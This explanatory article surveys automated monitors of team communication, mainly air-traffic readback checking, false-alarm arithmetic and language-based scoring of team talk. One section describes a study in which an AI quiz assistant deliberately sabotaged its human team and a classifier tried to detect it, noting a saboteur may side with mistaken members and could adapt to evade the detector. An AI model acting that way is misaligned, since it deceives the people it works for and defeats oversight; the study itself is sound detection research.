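# Automated monitors of communication and errors in teams of people and AI

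## What a team monitor does and how its mistakes are counted

A team monitor observes what team members say or do and flags errors, misleading statements or unsafe decisions, but does not do the team's task itself. Air traffic control is a natural setting for one because pilots and controllers already check each other by a fixed routine. The controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it (the readback), and the controller listens and corrects the pilot if the readback does not match the instruction. Researchers have also tried monitoring on fighter pilots in simulators and on mixed teams, in which at least one person and at least one AI agent contribute to a shared decision.

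In July 1996 a controller near Melbourne cleared a small jet to climb to flight level 370, roughly 37,000 feet. The pilot heard 300 and read back 300. The controller missed the difference and marked 370 on his flight progress strip. According to ATSB's *Air-ground-air involving a Cessna 550, VH-KTK* (1996), the official Australian report, the error came to light when the crew told the next controller they were climbing to 300, and he thought the level unusual and asked his colleague. The error had no worse consequences. Software with a transcript of both transmissions could have flagged the mismatch before the pilot changed frequency.

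### What a monitor compares

Monitors check for factual or transmission errors, misleading statements and unsafe decisions, and each requires a different comparison. The Australian slip was a transmission error, which a monitor can find by comparing a message with an earlier one. This check doesn't require knowing what altitude the aircraft should fly at, which makes it simple but limited.

The limit mattered on 23 May 2022, when an Airbus A320 came within about 6 feet of the ground short of a runway at Paris-Charles de Gaulle. BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), the report of the French air accident investigators, traces the incident to a wrong altimeter setting. The controller gave the crew 1011 hectopascals when the correct value was 1001. An altimeter calculates altitude from air pressure and a local reference pressure that the crew enters, so a setting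 10 hectopascals too high put the aircraft about 280 feet below its displayed altitude. The crew read back 1011, as they had heard it. Three minutes later the controller gave the same wrong figure to an easyJet crew, who read back 1001, and she did not notice the difference.

A monitor that only compared readbacks with instructions would have missed the Airbus crew's wrong pressure and flagged the easyJet crew's correct one. The easyJet alarm might still have helped by prompting the controller to recheck the weather data. But to catch a wrong instruction that a pilot repeats correctly, a monitor has to compare the instruction with the facts, in this case the pressure in the airport's recorded weather broadcast.

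Misleading statements are harder to identify, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) uses large language models (programs trained on text) to judge the AI assistant in recordings of 25 quiz teams, each with three people and one assistant. The assistant helped each team for ten rounds, then attacked in 260 of the remaining 375 rounds across all teams. The models' instructions distinguish intentional sabotage from honest attempts that fail, and one version describes how a saboteur may side with those who are wrong when the people disagree. One wrong answer on a hard question is weak evidence of sabotage, so the monitor needs the speaker's record as well as the facts.

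To catch an unsafe decision, a monitor compares the decision with a rule or a predicted outcome. The tower at Paris had such a monitor, a minimum safe altitude warning, which projects an aircraft's path and sounds when the aircraft is likely to hit the ground soon. This kind of alarm works whatever the cause of the danger, but it comes late. The one at Paris sounded nine minutes after the controller first gave the wrong pressure, when the aircraft was 239 feet above the ground.

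### From capture to intervention

A team monitor turns a spoken sentence into a warning in six stages: capture, transcription, interpretation, comparison, verdict and intervention. If the team communicates in typed text, the monitor doesn't need transcription, but the other stages are much the same. An error at any stage passes on to the next.

Capture means obtaining the evidence. In radio traffic, even the boundaries of a message can be uncertain. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), which describes a large collection of air traffic recordings, notes that the signal from the pilot's push-to-talk button is sometimes missing, so software has to find the end of a transmission from the sound or the words. A worse problem is that some evidence never goes over the radio. BEA reproduces an analysis of altimeter-setting errors that French operators and controllers reported between 2020 and 2022.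 In 41 per cent of them, the crew heard and repeated the right value but then entered a wrong one. In another 28 per cent, the crew left the altimeter on its standard setting with no contribution from air traffic control. The controller gave a wrong value in 10 per cent. A wrong readback was missed in 14 per cent, so on these figures even a perfect readback monitor would address only about one reported case in seven.

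A transcription error that drops or adds a digit can create a mistake that no one made or hide a real one. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on readback monitoring, a controller calls flight CCA 118 and the pilot answers as CCA 1118. The paper attributes the extra digit to the pilot, but a program comparing only the text could not have told whether the pilot or the speech recogniser added it.

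The interpretation stage assigns a meaning to the words. *CALLBACK*, the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's newsletter of incident reports from pilots and controllers, describes a case in which a controller told a Learjet pilot, "Fly heading two zero zero", a compass direction. The pilot read back the call sign and "two zero zero", but took the number for an altitude. A monitor that checked only the digits would have found no error, because they all matched. It would have needed to detect that the readback didn't say what the number referred to.

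Comparing a pilot's readback with the instruction is difficult because many readbacks differ from the instruction and are still correct. *SCOPE* gives two examples that a strict word match would flag, though only the first is an error. In the first, the pilot answers "turn right 30" to an instruction to turn right to heading 330. In the second, the pilot drops "straight-in" from an approach clearance and rewords the rest but keeps the altitude, approach type, runway and flight number, so the correct label is "correct readback".

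The monitor then judges whether the difference matters. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) gives each readback in its worked examples an error type and a risk level. If a pilot is cleared to 4,000 feet but reads back 5,000, the readback is labelled "critical" because the extra thousand feet could bring the aircraft into conflict with other traffic. Filler words and unusual ways of speaking a number do not count as errors. The designer must also decide how much evidence justifies a warning, which depends partly on how people react to alarms.

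A correct alarm has no effect until someone acts on it. The Paris alarm went to the tower, not the cockpit. About nine seconds later, the controller told the crew that he had a ground proximity alert and asked whether they were okay and could see the runway. The standard low-altitude warning includes the pressure and an instruction to check altitude, but he gave neither. The crew said afterwards that they had not heard him. BEA counts 30 valid alerts of this type among French approach incidents from 2019 to 2022. In 19 of them, the controller either said nothing (4 cases) or used non-standard wording (15).

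### Choices that recur in the design

A monitor can work live or after the event. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes an after-the-event method for pairs of French fighter pilots in a Rafale simulator. The researchers counted hesitations, unexpected silences, overlapping speech, self-corrections, and requests to repeat or to report the situation in transcripts of the pilots' radio talk. They compared these counts with the lead pilot's heart rate and pupil size to find the shared tasks in which teamwork was most likely to break down. Usable data came from only three pilots over nine missions, so the study mainly demonstrates the method. Analysis after the event can improve training, but it cannot stop an error as it happens. A live monitor has to base each judgement on a stretch of the interaction so far, called its observation window. Musaffar and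 colleagues compared windows of ten rounds, five rounds and one. A longer window provides more evidence, but it also allows more time for harm before the monitor reaches a judgement.

Monitors also differ in whether they use what team members say or what they do as evidence. The quiz assistant only proposed answers and sent no chat messages, so the classifier had to use those answers, the people's chat and the weight each person gave to each teammate. In aviation, the British and Dutch air navigation services have installed ground systems that don't use speech. The aircraft's transponder transmits the pressure setting in use on board, and the system compares it with the true local value. It can therefore detect when a crew repeats the right number over the radio but enters the wrong one, which no radio monitor can do.

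Some designers give the monitor information about the task, while others withhold it so that the same monitor might work for many kinds of team. Musaffar and colleagues hid the quiz questions and answer options from their classifier and present its success as detection from behaviour alone. They write that the classifier had no access to the correct answers, but the prompt in their appendix lists the correct option for every round. A classifier with that list can detect when the assistant is wrong, so it has a good deal of information about the task even without the questions.

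Whom a monitor should warn depends partly on how the team communicates. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes three patterns: a hub-and-wheel, where messages pass through one central member; a chain, where they follow rank; and a star, where anyone may speak to anyone. A monitor beside the central member of a hub-and-wheel team can capture most of the traffic and reach everybody through one person, but it depends on that person, as in the Paris tower. In a star, it needs access to every channel. If the suspect is an AI member, a warning to the whole team also informs the suspect, and Musaffar and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee detection of an adversary that adapts to the detector. Rauffet, who pictures the monitor as a coach outside the team, warns that too many or too few interventions could disturb the dialogue it is meant to support.

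Hughes and Habli examined 53 papers on human-AI teams and found that the term covered five types of team, so a result from a quiz team may not apply to a control room.

### Four measures and the formula that links them

A monitor can miss a real error or flag something harmless. Four quantities describe how often this happens.

- The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real errors that the monitor flags. Many papers call it recall.
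- The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags.
- Prevalence, *p*, is the share of real errors among all the cases that the monitor receives.
- The false alarm share is the share of all alarms that are wrong. Some projects call it the "false alarm rate", so it pays to check what a published figure divides by.

The link between them takes two lines of counting. Out of *N* cases, *pN* are errors, and the monitor flags *dpN* of these. The other (1 − *p*)*N* cases are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of them. Dividing the wrong alarms by all alarms removes *N*:

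false alarm share = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*)

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, and one message in a hundred contains an error. Of 10,000 messages, 100 contain errors, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so 85 per cent of its 585 alarms are wrong. This happens even though the monitor is working as specified, because harmless messages outnumber errors by 99 to 1, and 5 per cent of the harmless messages is more than 90 per cent of the errors.

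One message in a hundred is a realistic figure. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* cites earlier research that puts errors at between one in a hundred and one in sixteen air traffic communications. The table applies the formula at those two values and at an even split. Its last column uses the 100 per cent detection rate and 17.8 per cent false positive rate that Musaffar and colleagues report for their fine-tuned classifier when it judged single rounds. A fine-tuned classifier is one with extra training on examples of the task.

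| Prevalence | False alarm share if *d* = 90%, *f* = 5% | If *d* = 90%, *f* = 1% | If *d* = 100%, *f* = 17.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 1% | 15% |
| 1 in 16 | 45% | 14% | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 52% | 95% |

The last column is a calculation, not a forecast, because a classifier's rates may change with the team and the task. In the quiz recordings the assistant attacked in 42 per cent of rounds, and at that frequency about 20 per cent of the classifier's alarms are false. If a similar assistant lied once in a hundred rounds, the same classifier would raise about eighteen false alarms for every correct one.

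At low prevalence, a better detection rate barely reduces the share of alarms that are false. In the one-in-a-hundred case, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent lowers that share from 85 to 83 per cent, while cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent lowers it to 52 per cent. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because a monitor that never gave a warning would score 99 per cent. Musaffar and colleagues drop accuracy for their single-round test for this reason, although the problem is smaller in their data because a classifier that called every round helpful would be right 58 per cent of the time.

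The calculation is simple, but reliable values for it are hard to find. Prevalence depends on what one counts. The reports that BEA cites from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, contain only 0.1 to 0.2 missed readback errors per 10,000 flights, far below the rates above, because they count only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The detection rate is even harder to measure, since it requires a list of all the real errors, including those that neither the monitor nor the team caught. For the French altitude alarm, no one could supply even the number of alerts, because the air navigation service did not record them automatically and controllers often left out those that they thought untimely or did not understand.

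### Shared mental models and over-reliance

A shared mental model is the members' common understanding of the task, the plan and who does what. Hughes and Habli use a definition of human-AI teaming from an earlier review that includes a shared mental model, mutual communication and trust. Readbacks are meant to keep the members' understanding the same. The Paris flight went wrong in two ways. On the first approach, the controller and the crew had exchanged the same pressure, but it was wrong. After the crew broke off the landing, the tower controller gave them 1001, they read back 1011, and he missed the error. The two sides now had different values without knowing it, and the aircraft flew a second approach just as low. A monitor that measures only agreement could have detected the second problem but not the first.

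Over-reliance on automation means trusting a system further than its performance warrants, usually by no longer checking what it does not flag. People rely on each other in the same way. The Airbus captain told investigators that he would have expected the controller to react if the controller had heard an incorrect readback, so he took the silence as confirmation. People can draw the same conclusion when a monitor raises no alarm, and the habit is hard to unlearn because they are so rarely wrong. In the example of 10,000 messages, 9,415 pass without an alarm and only 10 of those contain an error. Somebody who trusted every unflagged message without checking it would be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time, and would seldom discover that the monitor misses one error in ten.

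The opposite failure is to ignore a system that is right. BEA recounts a night approach to Kosrae in Micronesia in 2015, in which the crew of a Boeing 737 had forgotten to change the altimeters from the standard setting and were about 170 feet too low. The aircraft's terrain alarm sounded twice. The crew blamed an inaccurate navigation system and continued their descent.

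## Scoring how teams talk, from word statistics to language models

Early attempts to automate the analysis of team talk aimed to estimate how well a team had done a task, not to find errors. A group based mainly at New Mexico State University tried this in the early 2000s, using transcripts of what team members said. Psychologists already did this by hand. They coded each remark as, for example, a question or an acknowledgement, and compared the counts with the team's results. *Using Team Communication to Understand Team Cognition* (Cooke, Gorman and colleagues, 2005) cites a study in which one hour of talk took 28 hours to transcribe and code.

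A simpler approach ignores the words. If people press a button to talk to a particular teammate, a computer can log who talks to whom and for how long. In *Some Promising Results of Communication-Based Automatic Measures of Team Cognition*, Kiekel, Cooke and colleagues (2002) proposed a method called CHUMS for analysing the order of such events, and used latent semantic analysis for the content of speech. The amount of talk alone is an uncertain guide to team quality. Some of the studies that Cooke and colleagues review found that better teams talked more, while others found no such difference.

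### How latent semantic analysis works

Latent semantic analysis turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how alike two passages are even if they share no words. It starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each passage, with words as rows and passages as columns. In practice the counts are weighted to favour words that carry specific meaning, but raw counts are enough for an example with three utterances.

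| Word | "lower altitude" | "lower height" | "good photo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| altitude | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| height | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| photo | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per word. The program compares two utterances by the angle between their arrows, or more exactly by its cosine:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

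A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. On the raw counts, the first two utterances have a cosine of 0.5 because they share one of their two words. The third has a cosine of 0 with both.

The next step reduces the number of dimensions with singular value decomposition, which finds new axes for the table and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. Here the three axes have strengths of √3, √2 and 1. The strongest captures what the first two utterances have in common, the second captures the third utterance, and the weakest separates "altitude" from "height". Dropping the weakest axis puts the first two utterances at (1.22, 0) and the third at (0, 1.41), so the cosine between the first two rises from 0.5 to 1. The program then treats "altitude" and "height" as synonyms because both occurred with "lower", although they never occurred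 together.

Real applications keep a few hundred axes. Martin and Foltz used 300 in *Automated Team Discourse Annotation and Performance Prediction Using LSA* (2004), and built their table from transcripts, training documents and interviews about drones. The method ignores word order because a passage's vector combines the vectors of its words.

### From a transcript to a mission score

Martin and Foltz had 67 transcripts from 11 teams flying a simulated drone. Each team had three members with different roles, who had to share information to photograph a series of targets. The simulator scored each mission on fuel and film use, photographic errors, time spent in alarm states and missed waypoints. To predict the score of one transcript, the program found the ten most similar transcripts from other teams and averaged their scores, giving more weight to closer matches:

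predicted score = Σ cosᵢ × scoreᵢ / Σ cosᵢ

The predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real scores, but this was calculated as if the transcripts were independent, although each team flew several missions. *Automated Team Discourse Modeling* (Foltz, Martin and colleagues, 2006) gives a correlation of 0.63 after correcting for this. The correction cuts the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, which is the square of the correlation, from 58 to 40 per cent. The method carried over to new missions in the same simulator. When the scores for comparison came from a different experiment, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.66.

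A prediction of this kind can succeed for the wrong reason. The same 2006 paper describes 230 simulated F-16 engagements, transcribed by speech recognition software. Models built from language and timing measures had correlations of 0.42 to 0.58 with experts' ratings of the teams, but similar models had correlations of 0.80 with the team's identification number and 0.63 with the day of the week. Talk evidently reveals much about who is speaking and how far into the week's training they are, and a model can use either as a shortcut to the rating. Martin and Foltz had guarded against predictions based on team identity by excluding a team's own missions from the comparison.

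Other measures from the same method describe how a team talks without reference to past scores. Communication density relates the length of a transcript's combined vector to its word count to estimate how much content the words carry. Lag coherence measures how quickly utterances become less similar as they get further apart, which shows how fast the team changes topic. Gorman, Martin and colleagues applied latent semantic analysis to submarine crews in training and could tell novice crews from more experienced ones by how closely their communications were related in meaning. A trainer might still struggle to turn these measures into advice.

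### Labelling what each utterance does

Labels describe the function of an utterance, so they are closer to something a team could change. Martin and Foltz used seven labels: acknowledgement, action, fact, planning, response, uncertainty and talk unrelated to the task. Their program labelled a new turn by finding the most similar turns that people had already labelled and adding up the cosine similarities for each label. It then kept every label whose share of the total passed a cutoff, usually 0.3 or 0.4. Two extra rules raised the probability of "uncertainty" for a turn with a question mark and of "response" for the turn after it. The question marks came from human transcribers, so a live system would need another way to recognise questions.

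Agreement between the program and the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.53. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people labelling the same transcripts reached only 0.62, and the program had trouble with the same distinctions they did. The program labelled an hour of talk in less than a minute, compared with half an hour or more for a trained person.

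Teams tended to score higher when a larger share of their talk was labeled as facts (correlation 0.32) or acknowledgements (0.34), and lower when more of it was labeled as responses (−0.32) or uncertainty (−0.46). None of these correlations is as strong as the whole-transcript prediction, but a trainer can see what kind of talk each one refers to. The direction of cause is unclear, since a mission that is going badly also gives people more to be uncertain about.

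Labels also preserve relationships between utterances. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Team Collaborative Dialogue*, Perera, Johnson and Wilber (2023) criticise the earlier work for producing broad scores that do not measure specific interactions. They count pairs, such as a question and its answer or an assignment and its acceptance. A reader can find an unanswered question in the record but cannot trace a low similarity score to a particular event. Their scheme arranges 55 labels in a hierarchy, so a program that cannot determine whether "Which one?" asks for clarification can use the broader label "query".

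Finer labels need more context. "Can you take a look at that error?" is a request between equals but an assignment from the project leader. Rare labels are also hard to learn. Perera and colleagues collected 4,035 sentences from the work chat of eight researchers and programmers over six months. Half the sentences in their training set simply gave information, and only 0.4 per cent expressed frustration. One person labelled the data after an initial trial with three annotators. The project had no measure of team performance, so the study provides no evidence of which labels correlate with good performance.

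### Predicting performance in simulated search and rescue

Two recent papers analyse whole transcripts again, with more teams and a different statistical method. Both use recordings from ASIST, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams of three searched for victims in the video game Minecraft. A medic treated victims, a transporter moved them and an engineer cleared obstacles. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 222 trials of 17 minutes each, from 111 teams. The score depended on the number of rescues.

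Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025), in *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*, began with topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same transcripts. They settled on 12 topics. The most probable words in one were "green", "blue", "hallway", "victims" and "red", and in another "yeah", "okay", "oh", "just" and "right". They then reduced each transcript to a list of 12 proportions, the share of its talk that belonged to each topic. A clustering program sorted the 222 lists into eight groups without using the scores, and the groups differed in performance.

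*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for this method. Mean scores ranged from 421 in the worst cluster to 635 in the best, and the clusters accounted for 18.5 per cent of the variation in scores, adjusted for the number of clusters. A baseline that clustered weighted word counts, reduced to 12 dimensions, accounted for 6.7 per cent. This baseline is close to small-scale latent semantic analysis. A different topic method, with six topics and 16 clusters, accounted for 25.4 per cent and cut the computing time from two hours to five minutes.

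Chance does not explain the link. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the trials 1,000 times, the result averaged 2.8 per cent and never exceeded 15.2 per cent. But they chose the 16-cluster version after comparing how well different versions matched the scores, and they ran the shuffling test only on that version. The clusters and scores also came from the same trials, so 25.4 per cent describes how well the method fits those trials. It is not directly comparable with Martin and Foltz's result, where the program predicted the scores of teams it had not used.

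Practice may account for part of the link, since teams may have talked differently and scored higher once they knew the task. Each team did two trials. In each of the four best clusters, 71 to 89 per cent of the trials were second attempts, while in the next three clusters at least 84 per cent were first attempts. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores alone poorly predicted whether a trial was a first or second attempt.

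Both papers present the method as a way to find struggling teams early. Given the first tenth of a transcript, the program chose the same cluster as it did from the whole transcript in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 per cent for always guessing the largest cluster. Agreement reached 76 per cent with about a third of the transcript and 90 per cent with half. These figures do not measure how well the program predicted a team's success. Agreement rises partly because the opening is also part of the full transcript, and with all the text the two choices would be identical.

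Even a correctly identified cluster predicts a team's score only loosely. The standard deviation within clusters was between 116 and 170 points, while the best and worst cluster averages were 214 points apart. Most teams also left their initial cluster between the 10 and 20 per cent marks, around the time the two-minute planning phase ended and the search began. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues propose that an agent check on the team at 10 per cent, consult measures of the members' traits before deciding whether to intervene, and check again at 30, 50 and 70 per cent. They do not report a trial of such an agent.

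The 2026 paper also uses the clusters to assess advisers. The recorded teams had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser. Teams with any of the six AI advisers moved between clusters differently from unadvised teams, while teams with the human adviser showed no detectable difference. Unadvised teams had the shortest expected path from the worst cluster to the best. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute this to stronger teams having ended up in the unadvised group, since 16 of its 28 trials fell into the top three clusters and none into the worst. But the clusters come from talk recorded while the advisers were advising, so an adviser who made a team communicate worse would also move its trials into lower clusters. This evidence therefore cannot distinguish weak teams from harmful advice.

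The strength of the link depended heavily on the task. In a bomb disposal game where teams could talk only while planning, the clusters accounted for 44.3 per cent of the variation in scores. For groups solving a logic puzzle with one right answer, the figure was 14.8 per cent. In a survival exercise it was 28.6 per cent, but with only 28 discussions the result was not statistically significant. The researchers reused the procedure but built new topics and clusters for each dataset, so the results do not show that a trained model would work on an unfamiliar team. The 231 bomb disposal trials also came from only 30 teams, and the same kind of repetition had inflated the early drone result.

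### Language models as annotators

A large language model can label talk from written instructions and a few examples, without the thousands of labelled turns that earlier programs needed. But its labels do not automatically reflect which talk goes with success. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to name the behaviour in each of their eight clusters. It labelled the worst-performing cluster "Good Communication", even after they had described the task and asked for labels that reflected performance. When they supplied the ranking, it labelled the worst cluster "Chaotic Efforts" and the fourth best "Rank-4 Team". They tested only one model and three styles of prompt, and note that stronger models might do better.

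The task is more manageable if people first decide what to look for. In *Predicting Teamwork Performance Using a Large Language Model*, a study from the US research company Riverside Research, Kartigueyan and Salisbury chose grounding and repair. Speakers use grounding to establish that they have understood each other, for example by repeating what a partner has just said, as pilots do formally in a readback. Repair means fixing a misunderstanding or a slip, whether the speaker or someone else corrects it.

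The researchers used ten YouTube videos of *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a game in which one player can see a bomb and another has the manual for defusing it. The pairs solved 30 of the 63 puzzles in the videos. To test the models' labelling, the researchers labelled 128 utterances by hand, about ten minutes of play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 80.5 per cent of these labels and GPT-4o matched 48.5 per cent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may perform differently.

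In the solved puzzles, players repeated each other's statements more often and corrected themselves less. Partners also more often responded to a statement meant to establish understanding by immediately repeating it. These differences passed the study's lenient threshold for significance but would not have passed the usual one after correction for multiple comparisons. Retired soldiers with bomb disposal experience used repetition far more than amateurs, but the soldiers appeared in only two videos and six puzzles.

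A classifier using three of these features and the puzzle's difficulty predicted success or failure with 88 per cent accuracy on a quarter of the data, or about 14 of 16 puzzles. Repeated tests on different parts of the data gave a safer estimate, averaging between 72 and 74 per cent. Always predicting failure would have been right 52 per cent of the time. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because the researchers had picked the features by comparing all 63 puzzles, including those used for testing. They also don't report a result for difficulty alone, so it is unclear how much the talk features contributed. A second classifier separated professionals from amateurs with 97 per cent accuracy, but labelling everybody an amateur would have been about 90 per cent accurate.

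Researchers can share few recordings of surgery, so some have also asked language models to write the conversations. Dias, Unhelkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models to Detect Team Mental Model Misalignments*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 24 exchanges between a surgeon, an anaesthesiologist and a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. The exchanges covered three critical phases of heart surgery, such as taking the patient off the machine. Half were meant to show a team with a shared mental model, and the other half a team whose members' understanding differed.

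Three experts judged each script and rated five very realistic, 15 moderately realistic and four not realistic at all. The researchers removed those four, and a fifth because the experts disagreed with its intended label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then classified all 19 remaining scripts correctly, ten as aligned and nine as misaligned. They were much less accurate when rating the severity of each misalignment as low, moderate or high. Claude matched the experts in three of nine cases, the expected result of random guessing, and GPT-4o matched them in five. Severity matters because the system Dias and colleagues envision would recommend a safety pause when it detected a high level of misalignment.

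Synthetic dialogues can make a classifier look more accurate than it would be with real teams, for several reasons. The writer knows the answer and has to make it visible in the words, whereas a real team may never say aloud what its members understand differently. Here the models that prepared the classification prompts also received the same five background studies that had guided the script writing, so the scripts and the prompts drew on the same idea of misalignment. Claude both wrote the dialogues and classified them, though GPT-4o's equal success suggests that this overlap was not essential. Filtering removed a case where people disagreed with the label, which can't be done in real operations. The text also had no speech recognition errors or interruptions.

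The sample was also small. A classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of aligned conversations would still have about a one in eighteen chance of classifying ten of them correctly in a row. An operating theatre produces far more harmless talk in a day than ten conversations.

### A weak team and a wrong statement

Scores and clusters identify teams that resemble unsuccessful ones, but a monitor that corrects errors has to find the wrong statement. Labels are more useful for this because they apply to single utterances, but a self-correction label marks a mistake the speaker has already fixed. Dias and colleagues tested whether the surgical classifiers could detect misalignment in a whole script, but not whether the classifiers could find the line where it began.

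Predictions also match expert ratings less closely when the stretch of talk is shorter. In *DARCAAT*, Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2008) tried to use the scoring of military teams to trigger alarms, working from recordings of convoy training in a simulator and in the field. Predicted and expert ratings correlated at 0.71 to 0.83 for whole missions, but at about 0.4 for single events of one to five minutes. The experts also agreed with each other less on short events.

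The project used an alarm to detect critical events, which it defined as anything that changed the scope of the battle or the commander's plan, or disrupted the tempo of the operation. An ambush could count even if every soldier responded correctly. The paper reports that the system detected 81 per cent of critical events with a 22 per cent false positive rate. If one event in ten were critical, about 71 per cent of its alarms would be false at those rates.

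However, the 22 per cent may be the share of alarms that were false, which would fit more easily with the paper's other figures. The paper also reports an "area under the curve", which usually means that the model ranked a critical event above an ordinary one in 95.6 per cent of possible pairs and so ranked 4.4 per cent wrongly. A system that missed 19 per cent of critical events and flagged 22 per cent of ordinary ones would rank at least 4.2 per cent of pairs wrongly, which leaves almost no room for any other ranking error.

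These systems tolerate poor transcripts well. Foltz and colleagues report that when speech recognition got 40 per cent of words wrong, the ability to predict a team's performance fell by only 10 to 15 per cent. A mission contains thousands of words, and the general pattern remains even when many of them are lost. This tolerance is a weakness for error detection, because the whole error can be a single digit. If "climb 370" and "climb 300" replace "lower altitude" and "lower height" in the small table above, the two utterances again have a cosine of 1, so the Melbourne controller's instruction and the pilot's mistaken readback would look identical. A space with 300 dimensions would preserve more of the difference, but it would still tend to place flight levels close together because people use them in the same contexts.

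## Checking pilot readbacks by speech recognition, 2017 to 2022

A pilot's readback is easier to check than most team talk because the controller has just said the correct answer. International rules also specify what the pilot must repeat, including any instruction that changes the aircraft's altitude, speed or direction. A readback monitor therefore needs both transmissions and a way to tell whether they mean the same thing, but it doesn't need a model of good teamwork or a record of past scores.

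### How often readbacks go wrong

Estimates of how often pilots make readback errors vary widely. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight US centres that control aircraft between airports. Pilots made 27 readback errors in 3,576 clearances, or about one in 130, and controllers missed three of the errors. Clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4 per cent of the total but accounted for 26 per cent of the errors.

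Other studies found more errors and found that controllers caught fewer of them. The range cited earlier, from one in a hundred to one in sixteen communications, depends partly on how researchers define an error, according to *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021). In the research that paper cites, controllers caught about 90 per cent of readback errors between airports, 63 per cent in towers and 50 per cent on approach. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of approach control with a 6 per cent error rate, in which controllers left 92 per cent of the errors uncorrected. Differences in method may explain some of this gap. Controllers may also notice a harmless error and choose not to correct it, so an uncorrected error is not necessarily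 a missed one.

### An early test at Kennedy airport

Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, tested speech recognition on 6,659 transmissions from John F. Kennedy airport in New York to find out whether software could check readbacks in airport towers. Their best model got 15 per cent of controllers' words and 32 per cent of pilots' words wrong. Pilots often gave only the value and left out the command, so the software had fewer familiar phrases to work from.

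The test included 220 "hold short" instructions, which tell a pilot to stop before a runway. Pilots repeated 199 of them in full. The software misrecognised 18 of these complete readbacks and would have raised false alarms on them, a false positive rate of 9 per cent. Even if it had caught all 21 incomplete readbacks, 46 per cent of its alarms would have been false. Incomplete readbacks were unusually common in this test, at nearly one in ten. If only one readback in a hundred were incomplete, 90 per cent of alarms would be false, assuming perfect detection and the same false positive rate.

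### How the HAAWAII system works

The European project HAAWAII built a more complete readback checker and tested it on recordings from an operations room. The German Aerospace Center led the project, which ran from June 2020 to November 2022. Its partners included NATS and Isavia, the air navigation services of the United Kingdom and Iceland.

Checking a readback starts with turning speech into text. In 2021 Helmke and colleagues reported that a model without local training data got 14 to 20 per cent of controllers' words wrong, and more than a quarter of pilots' words. A year later, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues reported word error rates of 3 per cent for Icelandic controllers and 10 per cent for the pilots talking to them. At the pilots' rate, a ten-word readback would still have about a 65 per cent chance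 of containing at least one error, if errors were independent.

The system then has to identify the aircraft. Speakers often shorten or omit callsigns, so it uses radar data to list the flights in the area and looks for the best match. If the recogniser produces "speed bird two alfa four" and the only similar flight is Speedbird 3A4, the system selects that flight but lowers its confidence. In the 2021 tests on accurate transcripts, using the radar list raised the share of callsigns correctly identified from between 75 and 84 per cent to 99 per cent. On automatic transcripts of speech from one air navigation service, the share rose from 79 to 95 per cent.

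Matching a callsign to a real aircraft could hide an error if the pilot really did say the wrong one. In the later test, the system missed a case in which a pilot clearly gave a callsign that no aircraft in the airspace had. The radar data also lacked about a tenth of the callsigns in the Icelandic recordings, and the researchers had no flight plans to fill the gaps.

Next, the system translates the words into structured commands, with fields for the callsign, type of instruction, value, unit and any conditions. In one example, a controller tells a flight to "reduce one eight zero knots" and contact the tower on "one one eight decimal seven zero zero". The pilot reads back "one eighty" and "tower one eighteen seven". The two transmissions share few words, but both translate to a speed of 180 and a frequency of 118.700, so the readback is correct.

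The previous transmission can help with this translation. The project summary *Highly Automated Air Traffic Controller Workstations with Artificial Intelligence Integration*, on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, gives the example of a pilot who answers only "two zero zero thank you". If the controller has just told the flight to climb to flight level 200, the number is probably an altitude, not a speed or heading. Even with this help, the system correctly extracted only 71 per cent of pilots' commands in the Icelandic recordings, compared with 92 per cent of controllers' commands.

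Finally, the system compares the instruction with the readback. It accepts a missing unit or a missing "left", but treats "right" in place of "left" as an error. For each flight, it tracks whether the readback is pending, correct or wrong. If the pilot doesn't answer within a set time, such as 30 seconds, the system records a missing readback.

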